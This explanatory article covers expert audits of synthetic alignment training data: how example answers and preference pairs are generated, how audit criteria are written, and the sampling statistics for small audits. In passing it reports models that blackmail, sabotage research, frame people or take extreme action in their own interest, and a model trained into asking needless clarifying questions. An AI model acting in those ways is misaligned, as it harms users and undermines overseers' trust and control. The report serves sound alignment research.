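# What small expert audits can establish about synthetic alignment training data

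## How synthetic alignment data is made and what an expert audit checks

Synthetic alignment data is text that one language model writes or labels to teach another how to behave, including when to refuse a request, how to admit uncertainty, and what to advise someone who wants help bending a rule. Developers used to rely on paid human annotators for this work, but models now do it far more cheaply. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) generated more than 105,000 synthetic training examples for a single task. They put the cost at about one cent per example, compared with roughly $1.30 for a human-labelled one.

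One specialist reading 340,000 examples at five minutes each would need about fourteen years of full-time work. Developers who want a qualified opinion therefore ask for an expert audit, in which qualified people review a sample against written criteria. Each item they review is one prompt with either one answer or two competing answers. The corpus is the whole set of items the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. Reviewers reject an item if they find it unfit for training, and the rejected fraction is the number of rejected items divided by the number reviewed.

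Expert audit samples are small. For *UPDESH* (2025), a synthetic dataset in 13 Indic languages, human annotators checked 500 items. The manual audit in *Agent-R²* (2026), which concerns synthetic office tasks, covered 100 items. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues had one clinician read 60 items from an earlier version of a medical corpus that now includes some 340,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs. Readers must therefore use a few dozen or a few hundred verdicts to judge a much larger body of text that nobody has read. Whether the sample can support that judgment depends partly on how the text was made.

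### Example answers

Current methods descend from Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. Their model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a short list of written principles. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted the principles better. These two stages produced what are still the two main kinds of synthetic alignment data. One is example answers, which a model learns to imitate, and the other is preference pairs, from which it learns to favour one answer over another. The guiding documents have since become much longer. According to *Constitutional adapters* (2026), the 2026 revision of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

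A pipeline that produces example answers starts from seed material, such as a principle, a policy clause or a handful of existing questions. The pipeline inserts the seed into a prompt template, a reusable instruction with a gap for the seed. The generator, the model that writes the examples, follows the completed instruction to invent a situation, write the user's request and answer it. A filter then removes the items that fail some test. The filter is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades, labels or sorts texts.

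In an invented example, the seed is the principle that an assistant should not help people deceive those who supervise them, and the template asks for a realistic request that tests the principle. The generator writes a message from a pharmacy technician who forgot to log the temperature of a vaccine fridge for two days, has an inspection in the morning and wants plausible readings to fill the gap. It also writes the assistant's answer, which declines to make up readings, explains that the inspector needs to know about the gap to decide whether the vaccines are still usable, and drafts a short note for the log. An LLM judge finds that the answer follows the principle, and the item goes into the corpus. A few thousand seeds with a few dozen variations each are enough for a corpus of more than 100,000 items.

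*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline used at Anthropic to make this kind of data. Claude reads the constitution and lists principles that bear on a known problem, in this case a willingness to take extreme action in its own interest. For each principle, it proposes types of prompt, then scenarios, and then writes full user messages, which it revises to remove patterns that appear too often. It drafts an answer under an extra instruction to follow the constitution. A fresh instance of Claude, given the relevant section of the constitution, then rewrites that answer. A related pipeline generates documents about the constitution and scores them for consistency, and the team uses the scores to filter them.

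The post doesn't describe a step where people read a sample of the finished items and count the bad ones, but people did look at the output. In a note to Claude included in the appendix, the writer complains that too many system prompts open with "You are" and that the imaginary users introduce themselves by name, which real people seldom do. The writer had presumably read a fair number of items.

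One model often does several of these jobs. In *Constitutional adapters*, Claude Opus 5 served as generator, rewriter and scorer. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a single open model to write new multiple-choice questions, label the correct options and answer the questions. The model attempted each question eight times, and the pipeline dropped those where no attempt matched the label, which removed about 8% of the multiple-choice items. This kind of filter catches questions where the model's answers contradict its label. It can't catch an error the model makes consistently, because the label would contain the same error, which is one reason to include a human specialist in the process.

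Training on example answers is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer gives the model a prompt and adjusts the model's weights to make the example answer more probable, token by token. The procedure doesn't distinguish the parts of the answer that matter from the rest. In the fridge example, it trains the model to imitate the refusal to invent readings, but also the friendly tone, the offer of a draft note and any factual errors.

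### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that makes one of them the preferred response and the other the dispreferred response. (Most datasets call them "chosen" and "rejected". A "rejected" answer in this sense is a normal part of a good item and has nothing to do with a reviewer's rejection of the item.)

Banerjee and colleagues used a common method. A generator received a randomly chosen persona and wrote a conversation of one to three turns in that character. It then answered the final message twice, with different random seeds. A larger model, the LLM judge, compared the two answers 32 times, and the majority vote decided the label. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers because LLM judges tend to favour an answer for its position. On the helpfulness task, an average of 91.9% of the individual votes agreed with the majority. Banerjee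 and colleagues point out that a judge this consistent need not share human preferences.

Other pipelines build the contrast on purpose. *SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drew sets of 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models. One model wrote requests designed to provoke a violation, and a second model tried to answer within the rules. When an LLM judge found that an answer broke the rules, that answer became the dispreferred response, and the model to be trained was given the rules and wrote the preferred response. A Google DeepMind team working on Gemini 3 Flash used a simpler method. It generated the preferred response with a description of the wanted trait in the instructions and the dispreferred response without one.

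In one invented pair, a user who has taken an antidepressant for three years feels well and asks whether to stop. The first answer congratulates the user and says to go ahead. The second warns that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and suggests halving the dose for three days before quitting. The LLM judge labels the second answer as better, and most readers would agree. A psychiatrist might accept the label too but still reject the item, because three days is far too short a taper after three years.

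Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the dispreferred one, and uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference to limit drift. The model learns from the differences between the responses, so if the preferred ones are usually longer, it also learns to favor length. Because the objective is relative, the model can meet it by making the dispreferred response less likely. When the Google DeepMind team tried ordinary DPO, the model mostly drove the dispreferred responses down to very low probabilities and did little to make the preferred ones more likely.

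An auditor therefore checks whether a model should imitate an example answer. For a pair, the auditor checks whether the label marks the better answer as preferred and whether the two answers differ in the respect the developer cares about. Both checks may apply to the same item. Banerjee and colleagues followed standard practice and ran SFT on the preferred responses, then DPO on the pairs. SFT therefore also trained the model to imitate answers that were preferred only because the alternative was worse, as it would have with the three-day taper.

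Some laboratories also use synthetic conversations for reinforcement learning, where the model in training writes its own answers and a grader scores them. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, describes conversations made by combining fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, with twelve domains, such as law and medicine. Every conversation has grading criteria attached, which an auditor would have to read as closely as the conversations.

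### How practitioners check their data

*Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes everyday practice, whereas published pipelines give the official picture. It draws on interviews conducted between May and August 2024 with 29 people at 14 organisations in the United States. Of these, 19 were practitioners building generative AI and 10 were experts in responsible AI.

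Participants most often validated data by looking at some of it, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One inspected examples every few weeks. Another would generate a dataset and scroll through it to check whether it made sense and followed the instructions. A participant who simulated user data had no method for evaluating it yet and judged it by how useful it was downstream. One team relied on the generator's own confidence, treating items above 90% as high quality, though the participant who described this recognized that it was circular. Only a few had run small studies with human experts, such as doctors or trust-and-safety professionals. One practitioner said "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now" because everything else was urgent.

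The sample is small and comes from one country, and practice may have changed in the two years since. The interviews are good evidence that informal checking was normal in mid-2024, but they don't reliably show how common each habit is today.

Eyeballing catches some faults. One practitioner wanted test prompts that reflected a range of social identities, but all the responses were about tacos. Manual inspection showed that a single example in the prompt, which mentioned Mexican food, was overriding other instructions. A handful of items is enough to expose a fault that affects every item, but probably not one that affects one item in 300. Someone who scrolls until satisfied can't say how rare a fault would have to be to escape notice. An expert audit with a defined sample and written criteria can at least quantify that.

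### Three inferences behind one number

Suppose that experts read 200 items from a corpus of 300,000 and reject four. The developer reports a rejected fraction of 2%, calls the data clean and expects the trained model to behave. That conclusion takes three inferences:

- from verdict to true defect: the four rejected items really are defective and the other 196 really are sound;
- from sample to corpus: the 299,800 unread items resemble the 200;
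- from corpus to trained behaviour: a model trained on mostly sound items will act as the items suggest.

Each of these can fail while the others hold, and one failure can hide another. Suppose 4% of a corpus is defective, but the auditor happens to sample only from a generator whose items are defective 8% of the time, and the reviewers miss half the defects they are shown. The reviewers will reject about 4% of the sample, which matches the rate for the whole corpus only by luck, since the sample is unrepresentative and the verdicts are unreliable.

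An expert's verdict is weakest as evidence of a true defect when the criteria call for judgement. On the medical platform that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues drew on, clinicians compared two answers to the same case. Their agreement on which answer was safer had a kappa of only 0.306, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two annotators in Banerjee and colleagues' study compared 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on 60% of them. If there is a fact about which summary is better, at least one annotator was wrong on each of the other 20 pairs. A single reviewer would have produced a percentage without revealing this disagreement.

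*UPDESH* judges its whole dataset from a small sample. Annotators flagged one item in 500 for problematic content, and the paper takes this as "confirming the high quality of the resulting dataset". The quality may be high, but 500 items spread evenly over 13 languages come to fewer than 40 per language, so the check could easily miss a serious fault confined to one language. It also matters what the sample is drawn from. Banerjee and colleagues had people check 50 comparisons per task to test the judge that scored the finished models. These were not training pairs, which a different model had labelled, so the check gives no direct estimate of how many of the 105,000 training labels are wrong.

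Some synthetic datasets are small enough for an expert to read in full, so the audit doesn't have to rely on a sample. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5, given 60 hours to repair alignment failures in an early version of a stronger model, produced a training set of just over 2,000 examples. One expert could read them all in about a month. The expert might still misjudge some examples, and even correct judgments on all of them wouldn't show what the model learns from the data.

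An audit that checks only whether the assistant behaved ethically can pass two datasets that differ greatly in how much they reduce misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had an unethical way to reach its goal and did not take it; an LLM judge had filtered out any transcript where it did. On similar test scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The team then produced new answers to such scenarios under instructions that encouraged explicit ethical reasoning, and applied the same filter. Training on the best version of these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

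The Google DeepMind team had the opposite problem, a model that overapplied what it was taught. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, the team generated examples of it doing so. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable by itself, so a reviewer judging them one at a time would have had no reason to reject any. Training on bad examples from a narrow subject can also lead to broad misbehaviour, which is called emergent misalignment.

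A corpus's effect also depends on the rest of training. Li, Wichers and colleagues found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can generalise differently if they first trained on different documents about how they should behave. In reinforcement learning, the scoring rule matters too. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models on the same synthetic conversations but with different rewards, so an auditor who read only the conversations could not have told the two runs apart. The model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on 7 of 10 evaluations outside the training data, while the model rewarded for generic helpfulness improved significantly on none.

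## Choosing the claim to test and defining a rejected item

An audit needs a specific claim to test, because no sample can show that a corpus is "good" in general. A testable claim specifies the corpus, the defect and what the developer wants to know about how often it occurs. One example is "Fewer than 2% of the 300,000 items going into training contain advice that a specialist would call dangerous." The auditor needs the claim before drawing the sample, because a sample that suits one claim can be useless for another.

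### What the sample is for

The most familiar claim is an estimate of the defect rate, which requires a random sample that reviewers judge in full. Some developers only want to show that the rate is below a limit. They can use the same kind of sample if they set the limit before seeing any verdicts. For example, a developer whose reviewers reject four of 200 items hasn't shown that the rate is below 2%, and changing the limit to 5% at that point would be fitting it to the result.

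An audit can instead aim to accept or refuse a whole batch. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces this method to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War, when testing every bullet would have left none to ship. NIST stresses that the purpose is to decide about the batch, not to estimate its quality. Such a plan risks refusing a batch of acceptable quality, which the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* calls the producer's risk, and accepting a bad one, which it calls the customer's risk. Suppose reviewers read 200 random items and accept the batch if they reject no more than three. If they judge every item correctly, they will refuse a batch that is 1% defective about 14% of the time and accept one that is 4% defective about 4% of the time. They can save time by stopping at the fourth rejection, since the batch has already failed. But the fraction rejected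 by then tends to overstate the defect rate, because the count always ends on a rejected item.

To compare two pipelines, an auditor might read the same number of items from each, preferably written from shared seeds, even if one pipeline supplied nine tenths of the corpus. The pooled rejected fraction then estimates the rejection rate for an equal mixture of the two, not for the actual corpus.

An auditor who wants to discover kinds of defect should look where defects are likely, such as in items with low scores from the LLM judge, very long answers or odd templates. If reviewers reject 60 of 200 such items, the developer has 60 faulty items to sort by kind, but no estimate of how common the faults are in the whole dataset. A random sample is less suited to this purpose because a sample of 200 items has about an even chance of containing no example of a fault that affects one item in 300.

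*SimInter* (2026), a paper on simulated users for recommender systems, tested a filter that had sorted synthetic interview answers into three groups: exclude, flag but keep, and no issue. The researchers drew 35 answers from each group, and three of the researchers judged all 105 without seeing the filter's decisions. Their majority verdict on whether to keep or exclude an answer matched the filter's in 100 cases. The majority excluded 32 answers, or 30%, but that figure mostly reflects the decision to take a third of the sample from the "exclude" group, so it can't be used to estimate the share of bad answers overall. *SimInter* notes that its accuracy figures aren't adjusted for how common each outcome is.

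### Writing the criteria

If reviewers can only tick "accept" or "reject", the developer won't know what was wrong with a rejected item. It is better to ask for separate verdicts on factual error, unsafe advice, departure from the behavioural specification and ambiguity. For example, a pharmacy technician might ask a model to "fill in the gap" in a vaccine fridge's temperature log with plausible readings. An answer that gives the wrong storage temperature contains a factual error. One that suggests using the vaccines before the gap is resolved is unsafe, and one that makes up the readings departs from the specification's principle against deceiving supervisors. The request may also be ambiguous, because if the fridge has an automatic logger, the technician could mean copying real readings from the device, and a refusal would then be a mistake.

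The developer also loses information when reviewers can give only one reason for rejecting an item. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to check 2,000 human-labelled preference pairs and name one main fault in each pair it found unreasonable, so an answer that was both false and harmful counted under only one heading. The published counts also cover only about a quarter of the 2,000 pairs, which makes them a weak basis for estimating any defect rate.

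Each verdict needs a severity rating. The standards body ASTM defines a major defect as one that is likely to cause failure or materially reduce a product's usefulness for its intended purpose. A minor defect has little bearing on use. ASTM treats critical defects as a third class, which an auditor of alignment data might reserve for answers that could get someone hurt if a model imitated them. A stilted greeting would be minor. But the rating applies to a single item, and a stilted greeting in every item could still teach the model a habit.

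The guide then has to state how the verdicts combine. One possible rule is to reject an item for any critical or major defect and only record minor ones. *Agent-R²* reports an audit of 100 synthetic office tasks. The questions fully matched the planned workflow in 86 tasks and partially matched it in 14, 99.8% of the grading criteria were valid, and 97% of examples had good visual presentation. A developer who tolerates partial matches and blank trailing pages would reject only the one or two examples containing the two inaccurate grading criteria, while one who tolerates no faults would reject between 14 and 19, depending on how far the faults overlap. The 99.8% is higher than the other figures partly because it is a share of grading criteria, and each example has many.

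*QUEST* (2026) audited synthetic research tasks, and a single example could take more than an hour to inspect. Among 100 open-ended tasks, the auditors found two that were underspecified, four with faulty grading criteria and two with faulty reports. Many developers would call some of these faults minor, such as partly redundant criteria and repetitive paragraphs, but one report left out key requirements.

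Reviewers also need a rule for doubtful cases. The scoring guide for research papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) requires coders to give the lower score unless the paper explicitly shows that it meets the criterion, and to write a short justification each time. Strict rules like this can reject items that an expert would accept. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had LLM judges flag any item with a bad score on even one criterion, the judges passed only 33 or 39 of the 50 items that the clinician had accepted.

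### Better and acceptable

A preference label records only which response was judged better, so the preferred response may still be bad, as in the invented example of the three-day antidepressant taper. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) quotes a real example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset of human comparisons, in which the preferred response tells the user, "I think you need to get a new mom."

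Specialists' preferences have the same limitation. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two answers and scored each for safety and accuracy. The preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons and no higher on accuracy in 39.0%. Most of these were ties. The preferred answer scored lower on harmlessness in only 4.0% of comparisons, so clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated as more dangerous. But two tied answers can both be safe or both be dangerous, and the preference doesn't show which. Across the wider dataset, the model that ranked highest on preference failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings.

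Some annotation schemes let people say that both answers are bad. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offered annotators six grades of preference and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid". Three to five people judged each pair, and a single vote for the seventh option removed the pair. An auditor can ask separately whether the preferred response is better and whether it would be acceptable as an example answer.

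The second question clearly matters if the developer also uses the preferred responses for SFT. For DPO, the evidence is mixed. *AIR* (2025) compared sets of pairs with similar score gaps between the two answers, and training on pairs with high-scoring preferred responses beat training on pairs with low-scoring ones by 9.35 points overall. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found only small differences between training on 2,000 high-quality pairs and 2,000 low-quality pairs, and which set did better depended on which of the two models was tested. But both answers in each of those pairs had identical scores, which left DPO little contrast to learn from. The *AIR* setup is closer to ordinary training, but its largest gains were in instruction following and reasoning, which are weak evidence about safety.

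### One audit, several rejected fractions

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in enough detail to show how much depends on the combining rule. The method starts from near misses, such as an answer with three bullet points to a prompt that asked for exactly two. In an ordinary preference pair, a corrected answer is preferred to the near miss. The researchers then have another model write a new prompt that the three-bullet answer is meant to satisfy, and they add a second pair in which that answer is preferred to the corrected one.

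Annotators checked 200 of these reversed pairs, 100 with prompts written by Google's Gemini and 100 with prompts written by the Chinese model Kimi. Three annotators judged each pair, seeing the new prompt and the two answers in random order, without the label. They judged whether the prompt was natural, whether the answer meant to satisfy it did so, which answer was better, and whether the prompt gave away the answer's content. The majority decided each point.

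| Majority verdict | 100 pairs with Gemini prompts | 100 pairs with Kimi prompts | All 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt is natural | 99.0% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Answer satisfies the prompt | 100.0% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Preference direction is correct | 100.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Prompt gives away the answer | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Pair passes all four tests | 99.0% | 67.0% | 83.0% |

The rejected fraction is 1% if a wrong preference direction is the only ground for rejection, and 17% if an item must pass all four tests. It drops to 8% if the auditor tolerates unnatural prompts as a minor defect. These prompts typically carried over fussy requirements such as exact paragraph counts or forbidden words.

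The majority votes record 34 failures in total, and the strict rule rejects 34 items, so each rejected item failed exactly one test. In 13 of them, the preferred answer was better than the other but didn't satisfy the prompt, so a check of the labels alone would have passed them.

The number of rejected prompts also depends on how the reviewers' judgements are combined. By majority vote, 18 prompts (9%) were unnatural. Of the 600 individual judgements, 77 were unfavourable, so if one were enough to reject a prompt, the count would rise to between 41 and 59 (20% to 30%).

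The even split between Gemini and Kimi prompts suits a comparison of the two but makes the overall 83.0% hard to use. In a corpus with nine Gemini prompts for every Kimi prompt, the same results would give about 96%. The audited pairs were also held out from training. Gemini wrote the prompts for the reversed pairs that the researchers did train on, so Gemini's 99.0% is the better guide to those pairs.

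### Pilot rounds and frozen criteria

Reviewers rarely know all their criteria before they start. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners built checks for a model that extracted names from tweets, and graded some of its outputs as they worked. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. The paper calls this criteria drift. In an audit, it would mean that reviewers judged item 150 by different criteria from item 10.

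The usual remedy is a pilot. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends running a trial round, revising the guide and running a second round with the same experts, and reports that two rounds are usually enough. The team should exclude the pilot items from the rejected fraction because it shaped the criteria around them. The pilot is therefore a good place to use a sample chosen to discover defects. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar separation to labelling guides for language models. Its procedure revises the guide on one set of items, tests the revision on another, and never uses the test results to revise the guide.

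A team also needs a way to tell when the guide is ready. The final check of *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a guide to labelling the steps that AI agents take, used 32 fresh records containing 990 steps. No step needed a new category, no labeller abstained, and the definitions didn't contradict one another. The paper also reports high agreement between labellers, but doesn't use it as a criterion for readiness, since labellers can agree perfectly while applying a faulty guide.

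Reviewers will still find new faults after the team freezes the guide. They can log these separately without changing the original count. If a fault is too serious for that, the team has to change the guide and review every item again.

### Who counts as an expert

Reviewer qualifications are fairly easy to specify for questions of fact. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for items in other languages. Whether an answer departs from the behavioural specification is also largely a factual question, but it concerns a document, so the right reviewer is someone who knows that document well. An excellent cardiologist may not.

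Questions of value are harder for experts to settle. A psychiatrist can say how quickly to reduce an antidepressant. If a patient has heard the warning and still wants to stop at once, though, whether an assistant should keep helping is partly a question of autonomy, on which medical training gives no special authority. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the view that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company surveyed more than 1,000 people, found that they largely agreed with its published specification, and changed the specification to address some disagreements. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank answers and propose criteria. The stated aim was to show trade-offs between values, not to find one correct answer.

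*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, which enforces one interpretation, from descriptive labelling, which measures how legitimate judgements vary. A rejected fraction is meaningful only under prescriptive labelling, because otherwise it depends on who is on the panel. The developer can write its answer to the value question into the guide, and reviewers check whether items follow it.

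If the developer has no settled answer, reviewers can put the item in a separate category. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), coders marked response quality as "subjective" when they could make a compelling case for both a high and a low rating, such as when a model declined to answer a controversial question. Auditors who use such a category should publish how many items went into it, because reviewers can also use it to avoid hard verdicts.

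## What a sample of 50 to 500 items can show

Sampling limits what a small audit can show even when everything else goes right. The calculations below assume that every item in the corpus has the same chance of selection, and that reviewers reject every defective item and no sound one. Real audits usually do worse, because similar items come in clusters and reviewers make mistakes.

### The chance of meeting a defect

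Suppose a share p of the corpus is defective. A randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − p, and n such items are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one defect is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The clinician who checked the MeditronFO data read 60 items. A random sample of that size has a 45% chance of containing a defect that affects 1% of items, and a 6% chance of containing one that affects 0.1%. In a corpus of 300,000 items, the rarer defect would affect 300.

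An auditor can also use the formula to work out how many items to read. To have a 95% chance of encountering a defect that affects 1% of items, an auditor needs to read 299 items. For a defect that affects 0.1% of items, the number rises to 2,995. An auditor with time for 500 items will almost certainly encounter the 1% defect, but has only a 39% chance of encountering the rarer one.

One example may not be enough to reveal a systematic fault, because reviewers can mistake it for an accident. A sample of 299 items has an 80% chance of containing at least two examples of a defect that affects 1% of items. Raising that chance to 95% takes 473 items.

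### When reviewers reject nothing

A clean sample, meaning one with no defects, makes high defect rates implausible but doesn't show that the rate is zero. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of items sampled, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 60 clean items, p is 4.9%.

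When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is close to 0.05, so the limit is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and the statistician James Hanley helped to popularise it in 1983. It gives a limit of 5% for 60 items and 0.6% for 500. A sample of 500 items with no defects is therefore still consistent with up to about 1,800 defective items in a corpus of 300,000.

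In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend an operation based on one such series.

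The upper limit is the worst rate that fits the data reasonably well, and a developer who treats it as the likely rate can make poor decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds may backfire when they are used in later calculations. If an audit rejects none of 60 items from one pipeline and ten of 500 from another, the upper limits are 4.9% and 3.4%. A developer who picked the pipeline with the lower limit would choose the one with ten rejections, mainly because more of its items had been audited.

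The paper recommends a Bayesian analysis instead, in which the auditor states which defect rates seemed plausible before the audit (the prior) and updates this with the verdicts. The results depend on the prior, even when the auditor tries to choose a neutral one. After 60 clean items, a uniform prior, which treats every defect rate as equally likely, gives a 95% upper limit of 4.8%. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives about 3.1%. The paper therefore favours priors based on real information, such as the results of earlier audits of the same pipeline. This is sensible if the earlier audits were sound and the pipeline hasn't changed much, but a sceptical outsider may accept neither assumption.

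### Intervals around a rejected fraction

When reviewers reject something, the auditor needs a range around the rejected fraction. The range in most textbooks is the Wald interval, f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the rejected fraction and n is the sample size. It works badly for rare defects. If reviewers reject nothing, its width is zero, as if the corpus were certainly clean.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the Wald interval's faults go well beyond that case. When the true defect rate is 0.5%, a nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 items, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. If a sample contains exactly one defect, the upper end of the interval is just above 0.5% with 591 items and just below it with 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one defect, and with 592 items the interval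 misses the true rate in all of them.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the Wald interval in simulations of language model evaluations. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The simulations drew the true accuracy evenly from 0% to 100%, but audits usually deal with rates near zero, where the Wald interval performs worse.

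Two alternatives hold up better. The Wilson interval asks which true rates are consistent with the observed count, and uses the spread that each candidate rate would itself produce. For x rejected items out of n, with z = 1.96, it is:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

With four rejections in 200, the centre is 2.9% and the margin is 2.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%.

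The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If experts reject x items in the sample, the lower limit is the rejection rate at which x or more rejections would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Over repeated samples, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

| Items rejected | Rejected fraction | Wilson 95% interval | Clopper-Pearson 95% interval |
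|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4–10.5% | 0.1–10.6% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 4.3–21.4% | 3.3–21.8% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0–3.7% | 0–3.6% |
| 2 of 100 | 2% | 0.6–7.0% | 0.2–7.0% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5.5–17.4% | 4.9–17.6% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0–1.9% | 0–1.8% |
| 4 of 200 | 2% | 0.8–5.0% | 0.5–5.0% |
| 20 of 200 | 10% | 6.6–14.9% | 6.2–15.0% |
| 0 of 500 | 0% | 0–0.8% | 0–0.7% |
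| 10 of 500 | 2% | 1.1–3.6% | 1.0–3.6% |
| 50 of 500 | 10% | 7.7–12.9% | 7.5–13.0% |

The upper limits for clean samples are higher than the rule of three gives because these intervals are two-sided. They allow a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%, which raises the limit from about 3/n to about 3.7/n. An auditor should state whether a reported limit is one-sided or two-sided.

For an ordinary estimate, Brown and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues both recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless someone needs its guarantee. An auditor might need it if a contract or release rule requires that the stated error rate never exceed 5%. At very low defect rates, Wilson's actual coverage can fall to about 84%. With 200 items, this happens at a true rate near 0.09%. The interval misses when the sample happens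 to include a rare defect, which puts the interval above the true rate and makes the corpus look worse than it is.

The choice between the two matters much less than the sample size. The widths in the table shrink roughly with the square root of the number of items. When 10% of items are rejected, reading ten times as many makes the Wilson interval about a third as wide.

Showing that a defect rate is below a limit takes more items than many developers would expect. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of items are defective, an auditor needs a sample of 149 items with no rejections, 236 with one, or 313 with two. An audit of 200 items can therefore support the claim only if reviewers reject nothing, which happens 13% of the time when the true rate is 1%. An audit of 500 items can support it with up to four rejections, but a corpus with a true rate of 1% would still pass only 44%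 of the time. Giving that corpus an 80% chance of passing takes roughly 1,000 items.

### Why the size of the corpus hardly matters

None of these formulas includes the size of the corpus, because the verdicts depend on the proportion of defective items. Each random draw has the same chance of hitting a defect that affects 1% of items whether the corpus holds 3,000 items or 300,000. This seems wrong to many people, since 200 items are a much smaller share of the larger corpus.

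Corpus size matters once the sample takes up a large share of the corpus, because each item read leaves fewer unread. If 1% of items have a defect, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of containing at least one of them in a corpus of 300,000. The chance is 46% in a corpus of 1,000 and 60% in a corpus of 100, where reviewers read 60 of the 100 items and only one is defective. The auditor can adjust an interval for corpus size by multiplying its width by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of items in the corpus and n is the number in the sample. With 500 items from a corpus of 300,000, this narrows the interval by less than 0.1%. With 500 from the roughly 2,000 examples that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote to repair another model, it would narrow it by 13%.

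Auditors in other fields meet the same objection. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits health plans in the United States, samples 30 files whether a plan has 100 eligible files or 10,000. Smaller plans complained that this exposed them to more scrutiny. In *An Explanation of the “8 and 30” File Sampling Procedure*, Valente (2001) answers that the sample supports the same kind of decision whatever the plan's size, and that reading every file in a very small plan gives the true result.

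A large corpus can still justify a larger audit, because the same defect rate means more bad examples. The developer may also want separate estimates for different parts of the corpus, which would require a sample from each part.

### Accepting or refusing a batch

In acceptance sampling, the auditor decides in advance how many items to read and how many rejections to tolerate. The binomial distribution then gives the chance that a batch with a given defect rate will pass. A plot of that chance against the defect rate is called the sampling plan's operating characteristic curve.

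Under one plan, auditors read 60 items and pass the corpus if they find at most two defective. The chance that the corpus passes is the sum of the chances of finding zero, one and two defective items. If 1% of the corpus is defective, those chances are 55%, 33% and 10%, so it passes 98% of the time. The table compares this plan with a stricter one and a larger one.

| True defect rate | Read 60, accept at 0 | Read 60, accept at 2 or fewer | Read 200, accept at 6 or fewer |
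|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 30% | 88% | 89% |
| 5% | 5% | 42% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 5% | under 0.1% |

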